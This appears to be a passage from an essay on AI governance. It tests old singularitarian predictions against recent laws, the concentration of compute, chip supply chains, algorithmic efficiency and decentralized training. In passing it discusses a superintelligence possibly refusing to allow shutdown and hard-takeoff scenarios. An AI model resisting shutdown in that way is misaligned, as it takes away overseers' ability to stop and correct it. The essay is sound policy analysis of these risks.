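American states have moved faster. California's governor vetoed an ambitious bill in September 2024, but a successor introduced in January 2025 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them, and report incidents. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December in return for amendments, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws use training compute to identify the models they cover.

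Illinois has passed laws on particular uses of AI. In August 2025 it banned companies from offering AI therapy, and since January 2026 its civil-rights law has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, but no court can enforce the accord.

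California's example shows that a legislature can respond within a year when it requires little more than disclosure. Europe attempted much more and took much longer. Neither could draft and pass a law during a takeoff that lasted weeks, but a law already in force would at least give officials someone to question and a plan to compare with events.

### Whether the rules took the predicted form

None of these laws requires developers to build in Asimov's laws or an unbreakable goal system. The closest requirements are about switching a machine off. California's vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. The European Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Both rules depend on the machine allowing itself to be stopped, and Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence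 would not allow it. But the European rule applies to programs such as those that sort job applications, for which a stop button is adequate.

The laws on frontier models instead resemble the legislation Yudkowsky imagined in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, which would have required researchers to report their Friendliness strategies. California requires a developer to publish its safety plan and can fine it for breaking the plan. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Neither law prescribes how to design a safe AI, so neither has made an immature theory permanent. A developer that learns something new can change its plan, and in California it must publish the change with its reasons.

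Legislators avoided writing bad safety theory into law by leaving most of the theory to the companies. This confirms part of Yudkowsky's dilemma about courts, because California's courts can check whether a company published a plan and followed it, but a company with a poor plan can comply fully. No law has forced good researchers to build worse AIs, the harm he predicted. Regulation might still be futile, in that companies can obey it without reducing the main danger.

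Hibbard's version has not been tried, because none of these laws requires a developer to satisfy an inspector before it trains or releases a frontier model. The European Commission can demand information, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market, but it acts on models that companies have already built.

### Whether the most advanced projects were the most careful

Yudkowsky proposed relying on the brightest researchers instead of regulation. In 2001 he also predicted that making an AI Friendly would take less than a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the project, so a careful team would be only slightly slower than a careless one.

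Yudkowsky had become much less hopeful by the time he wrote his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He reported that AI researchers did not see Friendliness as part of their problem. In his nightmare scenario, they would perfect powerful public techniques that could produce an AI but not a Friendly one, and a careful project would then have to redo thirty years of work. He singled out neural networks, the basis of today's leading models, as opaque to their users.

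Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records an October 2013 discussion between MIRI and outside critics, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky said a safe project would need a level of concern "way, way beyond" what he saw in existing AI projects. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a clumsy combination of machine-learning methods, with an architecture very different from one designed for safety. If he was right, careful projects would tend to fall behind, and the unregulated field would lack the safeguard Yudkowsky had relied on in 2001.

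The leading companies seem more careful than many of their rivals. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded seven companies on safety in July 2025. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI received Ds, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek received Fs. But no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent human-level AI from causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's alternative requires the leader to be careful enough to succeed at the first attempt, which is a much higher standard than being the best of seven companies.

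MIRI no longer relies on a careful project winning the race to build advanced AI. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, by a longtime critic of MIRI's plan to build Friendly AI itself, says MIRI gave up the plan mainly because of new evidence that the technical problem was hard. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that halting a technology tends to require everyone's cooperation, which is impossible to get. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It now calls persuading governments difficult but "the most viable path".

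## How concentrated computing power turned out to be

Chips reached Moravec's estimate for a brain, 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly when he expected. Nvidia's V100 (2017) does about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ in the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use, and its H100 (2022) does about 10¹⁵. Moravec had also predicted that a machine as fast as a brain would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. In 2022 Nvidia launched a graphics card for gamers, the RTX 4090, that exceeded 10¹⁴ and cost $1,599. These chips reach such speeds only when multiplying large grids of numbers, while Moravec had general-purpose instructions in mind. Even so, consumers can now buy hardware that is, by his estimate, fast enough to run a mind.

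Nobody could train a leading AI model on such a card in a lifetime. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic, to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. At 40% of its top speed, one H100 would need:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 5.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,660 years

The gamer's card would need about 10,000 years. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 6,750 H100s.

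Moravec had allowed for training a machine to take more computation than running it, but he underestimated how much more. A machine as fast as a brain would perform about 6 × 10²² operations during a twenty-year childhood, and GPT-4's training took about 330 times as many. The factory computer he imagined, 1,000 times as powerful as a brain, would have needed almost seven years at full speed to do that training.

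### Small teams with large budgets

A small team could do the work of building a large AI model, as Yudkowsky had thought, if somebody paid for the computers. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models, made by a dozen developers, that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or about half of GPT-4's total. Most of the developers were large companies such as Google, Meta and Huawei, but one was Inflection AI, which had about 70 employees and trained its model in 2023 after raising $1.3 billion.

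The count of 33 is approximate. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI sometimes estimated it from a model's test scores. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also listed 22 models that it thought were probably below the line but might be above it.

Renting an H100 chip cost around $2 an hour in 2025. At that price, the 14.6 million chip-hours needed to repeat GPT-4's training would cost about $29 million. But a developer also pays for experiments, artificial training data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. With the same shares, a newcomer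 whose final run cost $29 million would spend roughly $130 million to $300 million on compute in total, before salaries.

A newcomer might pay less by copying what worked for others. Denain and Wu found this effect at MiniMax, which devoted a larger share of its budget to final runs than OpenAI did, but not clearly at Z.ai. Three companies are too few to settle the question. The two Chinese firms did spend far less on compute for research and development. Over about a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024.

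The most advanced models cost much more than a repeat of GPT-4. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, so even free chips would not have made these models cheap. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million and used about 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running a single chip for 28,000 years. The estimate depends on vague public statements by xAI. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data, in *The price of the frontier*, shows the cost of the most expensive run rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026.

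### The largest machines

Hibbard's 2003 guess about "$5,000,000,000 computers", or about $8.6 billion each in 2025 money, turned out to be close. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents data on about 500 machines. The leading one in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 Nvidia chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. It needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households use.

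In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory. It had 27,648 chips and cost about $200 million. In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies' share of computing power rose from about 40% that year to about 80% in 2025. In 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

Companies have since built larger sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November was Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that will have more than twice that capacity and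 is due in 2028.

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought that somebody might create an AI by accident once a global network matched a million brains. Colossus alone matches two million by Moravec's figure. xAI has used it to train AI deliberately, and no AI has appeared in it by accident. The training method relies heavily on computing power and leaves the programmers with a poor understanding of the result, which is close to the brute-forcing that Yudkowsky warned Hibbard about.

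Yudkowsky's belief that computing power can replace cleverness has held up well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs, which helped for a while, but that these programs kept losing to simple methods that learned with more computing power. Yudkowsky expected this substitution to empower the lone hacker, but so far it has mainly empowered people who can buy a great many chips.

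### Who owns the chips

Researchers usually count AI chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would have the same top speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million.

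Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad. Epoch AI thought smuggling might be significant but was unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to come near the American total. Pilz and colleagues had also found the United States far ahead in March 2025, with 75% to China's share of about 15%, but they counted machines by location, and their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

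Some of the best-known developers own very few chips. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
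| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 |

The order is uncertain because the plausible range for Google DeepMind alone is 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million, a little under a third of the world's stock. Much of the rest runs other products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google and Meta use AI chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see.

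A government that wanted to know who could train a frontier model in 2026 would have to watch perhaps a dozen developers and the companies that rent chips to them, rather than everyone who owned a computer, as Yudkowsky had pictured.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Even the companies that own millions of chips depend on a handful of suppliers.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
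| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Contract manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | About 90% and 10% in 2020 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all; SK Hynix more than half in 2025 |
| Design of graphics chips for data centres | Nvidia (United States) | Over 90% in the early 2020s |
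| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (all United States) | 71% at the end of 2025 |

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Sastry and colleagues point out that the machines that produce these patterns took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML sells them to chip-makers such as TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Stacks of fast memory sit beside the processor so that it doesn't lose most of its speed waiting for data. Most of the companies at the end of this supply chain rent out computing power, though Meta keeps its chips for its own use.

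The singularitarians could not easily have foreseen this concentration. In 2001 more than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips, and AI researchers used the same processors as everyone else. As each generation of factories grew more expensive, most of those companies stopped trying to make the most advanced chips.

Nvidia's position is weaker than its share suggests, because the figure leaves out the chips that Google designs. Those came to nearly 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But TSMC manufactures both Google's and Nvidia's chips, so buyers depend on TSMC whichever they choose.

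China might eventually provide an alternative source of advanced chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by advertised speed, partly because American controls interrupted Nvidia's sales. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes many of Huawei's chips, has no extreme ultraviolet machines and uses older lithography that makes advanced chips less efficiently. A large state can spend years trying to replace a missing supplier, but the fringe group in Yudkowsky's argument could not build a chip factory, so it would have to buy, rent or steal chips that came from one of these companies.

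### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control computing power more easily than anything else that goes into AI. The paper has 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, and they disagree about which controls would be wise. They base the argument on four properties. Computing power is detectable, excludable (its owner can stop others from using it), quantifiable and the product of a concentrated supply chain. They rated the other inputs, and the trained model that results, in the same way:

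| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but they help explain why Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Pitt expected control to fail. All three were thinking mainly about algorithms and talented people, which are rated low or medium throughout.

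Epoch AI finds large data centres without any legal powers, using satellite photographs, building permits and company announcements. It often estimates a site's power from the visible cooling equipment. By its own reckoning, about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It has more trouble with sites below 100 megawatts, and repeating GPT-4's training would take only about 10 megawatts, assuming 6,750 chips at the roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus needs. Outsiders can therefore find the sites that train the newest models much more reliably than a site that could train the best model of 2023.

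Finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing, either. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, that owners could hide some underground or inside factories, and that developers might learn to spread a training run across many sites. An inspector would need the owner's records, which raises privacy questions.

Chips are excludable because two people cannot use the same chip at full speed at once. Whoever has the chip can disconnect anyone else, including a hacker, once he notices the intrusion, whereas nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm. But an owner who rents out chips excludes people only if he chooses to and knows who his customers are. A small group with $29 million might find it easier to rent under a false name than to smuggle hardware.

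Chips are easy to count and have published speeds, so a company knows how much computing power it has. Outsiders have to estimate it, which is why Epoch AI's figures for Google DeepMind vary widely. The H100-equivalent is also a rough unit, because it compares chips by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and chips with the same top speed can differ in how much useful work they do.

None of the four properties helps regulators much once a model exists. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model may run on a few dozen chips, far too few to detect by satellite. Small specialised models can also be dangerous while using little computing power at any stage. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated, partly to protect privacy. In these cases, the singularitarian argument that code can be copied and hidden remains almost as strong.

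### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Yudkowsky feared that a ban on AI would create a hardware overhang. The size of that overhang depends on how much of the growth in computing power comes from cheaper chips, which a ban might not affect, and how much comes from AI developers spending more.

Pilz and colleagues give the figures needed to separate them. Between 2019 and 2025 the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. The computing power that a dollar bought therefore grew by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.32, each year. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms show how much each contributed:

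ln 1.32 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.30

Cheaper computing accounts for about 30% of the growth and higher spending for about 70%.

Over a longer period, cheaper chips explain even less of the growth in training compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. In two years, then, training compute doubled four times, and cheaper chips explain at most one of those doublings. Developers got some of the rest by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But longer runs also cost more, because they use the hardware for more time.

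At the recent rate of improvement, a ten-year ban would produce a smaller overhang than Yudkowsky had reason to expect in 2001:

| Rate at which a dollar buys twice the computing power | Increase over a ten-year ban |
|---|---|
| Every 18 months | 100-fold |
| Every 2 years | 32-fold |
| Every 2.5 years, as in 2019–2025 | 16-fold |
| Every 5 years, if a ban halved the pace | 4-fold |

Without a ban, the computing power of the leading machines was growing about a hundredfold every five years because companies kept spending more. The abundance of computing power that Yudkowsky associated with delay arrived sooner without a delay. A ban could still make progress more sudden when it ended, since sixteen times as much computing power per dollar would become usable at once instead of gradually.

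### What a halt would do to chip investment

The last row of the table is a guess, but there are reasons to expect that a ban on AI would slow chip progress now, although it would not have when AI researchers could not afford supercomputers. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, and expected to spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. Not all of that goes on AI, but AI is the main reason for the increase. Nvidia has said its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. If they stopped buying, Nvidia would have much less to spend on its next design.

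Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better computers, which produce more capable AI, which attracts users and more investment. A ban on AI would interrupt this cycle. Chips would still improve, because sales of chips for phones, games and ordinary computing also fund better factories, as they did before AI became a large source of demand. But improvements that suit only AI would lose most of their market.

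A ban that stopped companies from training new frontier models but let them keep running old ones would have a smaller effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about equally in 2025 between research and serving its users. If the other four leading developers did the same, the ban would directly idle about 3 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 15%. Investors would probably cut back by more than that, because many are paying for data centres in the hope of better models. But companies would still need chips to run old models and for advertising. Because a narrower ban leaves more money for developing better chips, its supporters have to take Yudkowsky's argument more seriously.

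### The chips that already exist

A defender of the overhang argument can reply that it no longer depends on future chips, because existing chips would still work if all production stopped tomorrow. Epoch AI writes that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of their top speed, could in principle do the computation for one such run every 44 minutes.

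The chips would not wear out quickly enough to solve the problem. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 35% would still work after ten years. That would be 7 million H100-equivalents, more than the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. Meanwhile, researchers who kept working on paper might find ways to train an AI with less computing power.

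This reply strongly supports the claim that progress could be sudden after a ban, or if someone broke it. It gives less support to Yudkowsky's fear that delay would hand AI to less able groups, because a few large companies own most of the hardware. But those companies could sell it. When the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped paying people for computation in September 2022, many of them sold their graphics cards, and used cards became cheap. A ban on AI could have the same effect on a larger scale. The hardware in Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, so the 6,750 chips for a GPT-4-sized run would cost $236 million. At a tenth of that price, they would cost $24 million, and many more groups could afford them.

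## How quickly the hardware barrier falls

Concentrated hardware keeps small groups from building a dangerous AI only as long as it requires more chips than they can get. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that any such barrier would fall as chips got cheaper. The computing power a dollar buys has lately grown by only about a third a year, but researchers have been reducing the computation needed to train equally capable models much faster than that. Concentration may have delayed the small team he feared without ruling it out.

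### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP now matches one that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year ago, efficiency has tripled. Gains from better training data count as well as gains from better algorithms.

Companies rarely rebuild an old model with new methods, so researchers have to infer the rate from models that differ in many ways. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for how badly a model predicts text:

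L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's error, N its number of parameters, D the amount of training text and E the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. The researchers let each parameter and each piece of text count for more each year, then looked for the rate that best fitted the results. They found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold reduction each year. Their 95% range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly reduction of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

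That estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches it to reason or follow instructions. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 estimate, says that this assumption is false and that the true rate might be far lower.

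Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked from test scores instead. They put 179 models on one scale of capability, C, using results from 38 tests, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in one way at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of:

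e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

k is the weakest part of the estimate because it is based on only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of about 4, while using Llama 3.1 gives about 20. With all the uncertainty included, the factor ranges from 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, takes a simpler approach. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute required fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the lines Scher trusted showed a 57-fold annual fall, which the title rounds to 60. Some of the lines are clearly unreliable. One, based on two models released five weeks apart, fell 30,000-fold a year, while the next fell twofold.

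Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little compute a later developer needs to match an existing result. Followers can learn from the leader's model, and they know that the goal is possible. Ho and Denain's main estimate instead tracks the leading models and excludes those trained with help from a stronger one. Catch-up is the better measure for estimating when a small team could match a large company. But it may make recent models look better than they are, because developers aim at well-known tests and models that reason at length use more compute when they run.

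A commenter objected that the result depended on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed them, the figure fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. Both then predicted the least compute needed, by 29 September 2026, to match a DeepSeek model that had taken 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and the commenter about 13-fold, so they disagreed much less than the headline figure suggests. Epoch AI's best guess is a 10-fold reduction a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

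### How long a thousandfold cut takes

If compute requirements fall by a factor of *r* each year, a thousandfold cut takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln *r* years. The table's last column also includes the gain from cheaper chips, about 1.32-fold a year.

| Yearly saving in compute | Basis | Years to a thousandfold cut in compute | Years to a thousandfold cut in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
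| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 | 1.6 |

For a model as capable as GPT-4, a thousandfold cut would reduce the number of H100s needed for a 90-day training run from 6,750 to about seven. Renting those seven at $2 an hour each would cost around $29,000. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a cut of that size would take until late 2024 at the fastest rate in the table and until mid-2029 at the slowest.

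In Scher's data, the compute needed to train a model that scores just below GPT-4 fell 8.6-fold a year between GPT-4's release and July 2025, or about 150-fold in all. On that trend, 45 H100s could by then have trained a model with a similar score in 90 days, for about $195,000. That figure covers only one successful run, and a test score is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but a small company could afford it.

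Such savings may not continue. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain estimated by earlier work for 2012 to 2023. In small training runs, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest seemed to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grew with the size of the run. In their experiments, it cut the compute needed 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

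They conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. If so, part of the measured progress came from companies spending more on an existing invention, and the gain from switching to the transformer can't be repeated. But their experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so they had to extrapolate five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of large models.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

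In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which it judged comparable to leading closed models such as GPT-4o. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at about $5.6 million. The company used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and the remaining post-training only 5,000.

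The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's compute budget as Denain and Wu found at three other companies, the budget was between $25 million and $58 million. Buying the chips would have been a different kind of expense, about $72 million at the $35,000 per chip that xAI's Colossus cost.

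The chip-hours themselves look credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from V3's size and training data that it needed 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million chip-hours. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was a better model, but used about a seventh of the compute. Even if V3 had been no better than GPT-4, the compute needed would have fallen threefold a year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates as comparable to V3 or worse, took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips.

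DeepSeek is poor evidence that a lone hacker could overcome the hardware barrier, though. Its chief executive said that money had never been a problem for the company, but that the ban on shipping advanced chips was.

### Learning from a stronger model

DeepSeek gave V3 part of its skill by training it on reasoning produced by the company's R1 series. Using a strong model's output to train another model is called distillation, and it can greatly reduce the compute needed. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability for about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

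A team that relies on distillation therefore needs someone else to have trained a stronger model first. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not let a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP go beyond them. This matters for the overhang argument because catch-up rates such as Scher's include distillation, so part of the measured fall depends on large companies continuing to train better models. A ban on new frontier models would stop that, although developers could still distill from models that people had already downloaded.

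### Training over the Internet

A group that cannot buy a data centre might borrow many small computers, but it is hard to make them communicate fast enough. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips in a training run have to update one another several times a second, so developers normally keep them in one building. Large companies now want to link distant data centres because few places can supply enough electricity for one enormous site. Volunteers want to link home computers over much slower connections.

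*Agora* (2026) describes a training run that anyone could join. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics cards, and a few of the organisers' own trained a model called Pluralis-8B. A compression method cut the data passing between some stages of the model about a hundredfold. Machines kept dropping out, but the model improved at almost the same pace as one trained centrally.

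*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a much larger run, also open to anyone. It compares the result with INTELLECT-1, an earlier project that admitted only approved participants. A common approximation puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token of training text, which gives:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | How many times more GPT-4 took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
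| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 44 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 810 |

A rival company, 0G Labs (2026), says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters over ordinary connections in July 2025. The claim comes from a press release, and a parameter count does not show how much training a model received.

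By Scher's trend, Covenant-72B used over three times as much compute as the best methods would have needed to match GPT-4. Yet its developers call it broadly competitive with centrally trained models of its size, and compare it with Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that was well behind GPT-4. So a group with enough compute may still lack the methods or data needed to match GPT-4 with less.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year. At that rate, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass GPT-4's compute by mid-2027. Epoch AI considers even frontier-sized runs technically feasible, but thinks their organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Repeating GPT-4's training in 90 days would take about 41,000 high-end gaming cards, even if they worked as efficiently as chips in a data centre. A project that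 has to recruit tens of thousands of strangers would also be hard to keep secret.

Outsiders may find it easier to get computing power from a rich donor. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on computing power donated by the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang and his wife Lori. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the hardware used for such training. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters at a time and will learn from 18 trillion tokens, so the run should take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to DeepSeek-V3's total. It is due to finish pre-training on 1 December 2026. An open project can now work at that scale, but this one relied on a donation to do so.

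### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. A company that spends a thousand times as much as a small team also gets a better model for its money, so it stays ahead while its old capabilities spread.

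In their basic model, budgets stay constant and everyone gets the new methods. In practice, the leading developers have increased their spending and kept their best methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows if AI performance reaches a level beyond which further improvement isn't useful.

Whether the spread of AI capabilities or the frontier matters more depends on how a catastrophe would happen. A model used to make a pathogen only has to be good enough for that task, even if a company has a better one. Some useful models already take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single high-end gaming card could perform in under three weeks. Pilz and his co-authors think similar tools could help people develop weapons.

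Large developers could use their lead for defence, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, because a better model might still fail to find a cure for a disease that a weaker one had helped to design.

The frontier matters more in a hard takeoff, where the first AI to pass some threshold decides the outcome. The largest developer would probably build that AI, and a team with a thousandth of the compute would arrive years too late to affect anything. Governments would then do best to watch the largest developers. But if the first such AI stays under control and its owners do not stop anyone else from building another, each year less wealthy and perhaps less careful groups will be able to cross the same threshold. This is the same pattern as Yudkowsky's falling line, with large companies crossing it first.

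Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that overseeing large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". The table suggests that a group with a thousandth of a leader's compute would be delayed by two to six years if it had to train its own model. If a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, the delay is four to seven months, which is how far open models trail closed ones.

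### Fewer people

A small team also needs enough skilled people, and AI has begun to reduce the number required. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how he had set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The job would normally take a team, but Carlini supervised it alone. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the copies wrote about 100,000 lines of code, and the resulting compiler could compile Linux, an operating system with millions of lines.

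The compiler relied on an existing compiler for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slowly. The task also suited AI agents unusually well, because C is thoroughly documented and good tests already existed. No such tests exist for a new kind of AI. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the model that wrote the compiler.

Agents like these would save a frontier developer little relative to its budget. Staff account for less than half of the cost of developing a leading model, while algorithmic progress, even at the slowest estimated rate, cuts the compute bill by two-thirds in a year.

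AI agents could make more difference to secrecy. Hibbard argued that an outlaw project would need many people, some of whom would talk. Three people using a hundred agents would have fewer colleagues who might reveal the project. But if they rent the agents, the company that runs them can read their requests, and if they run an open model themselves, they need more chips.

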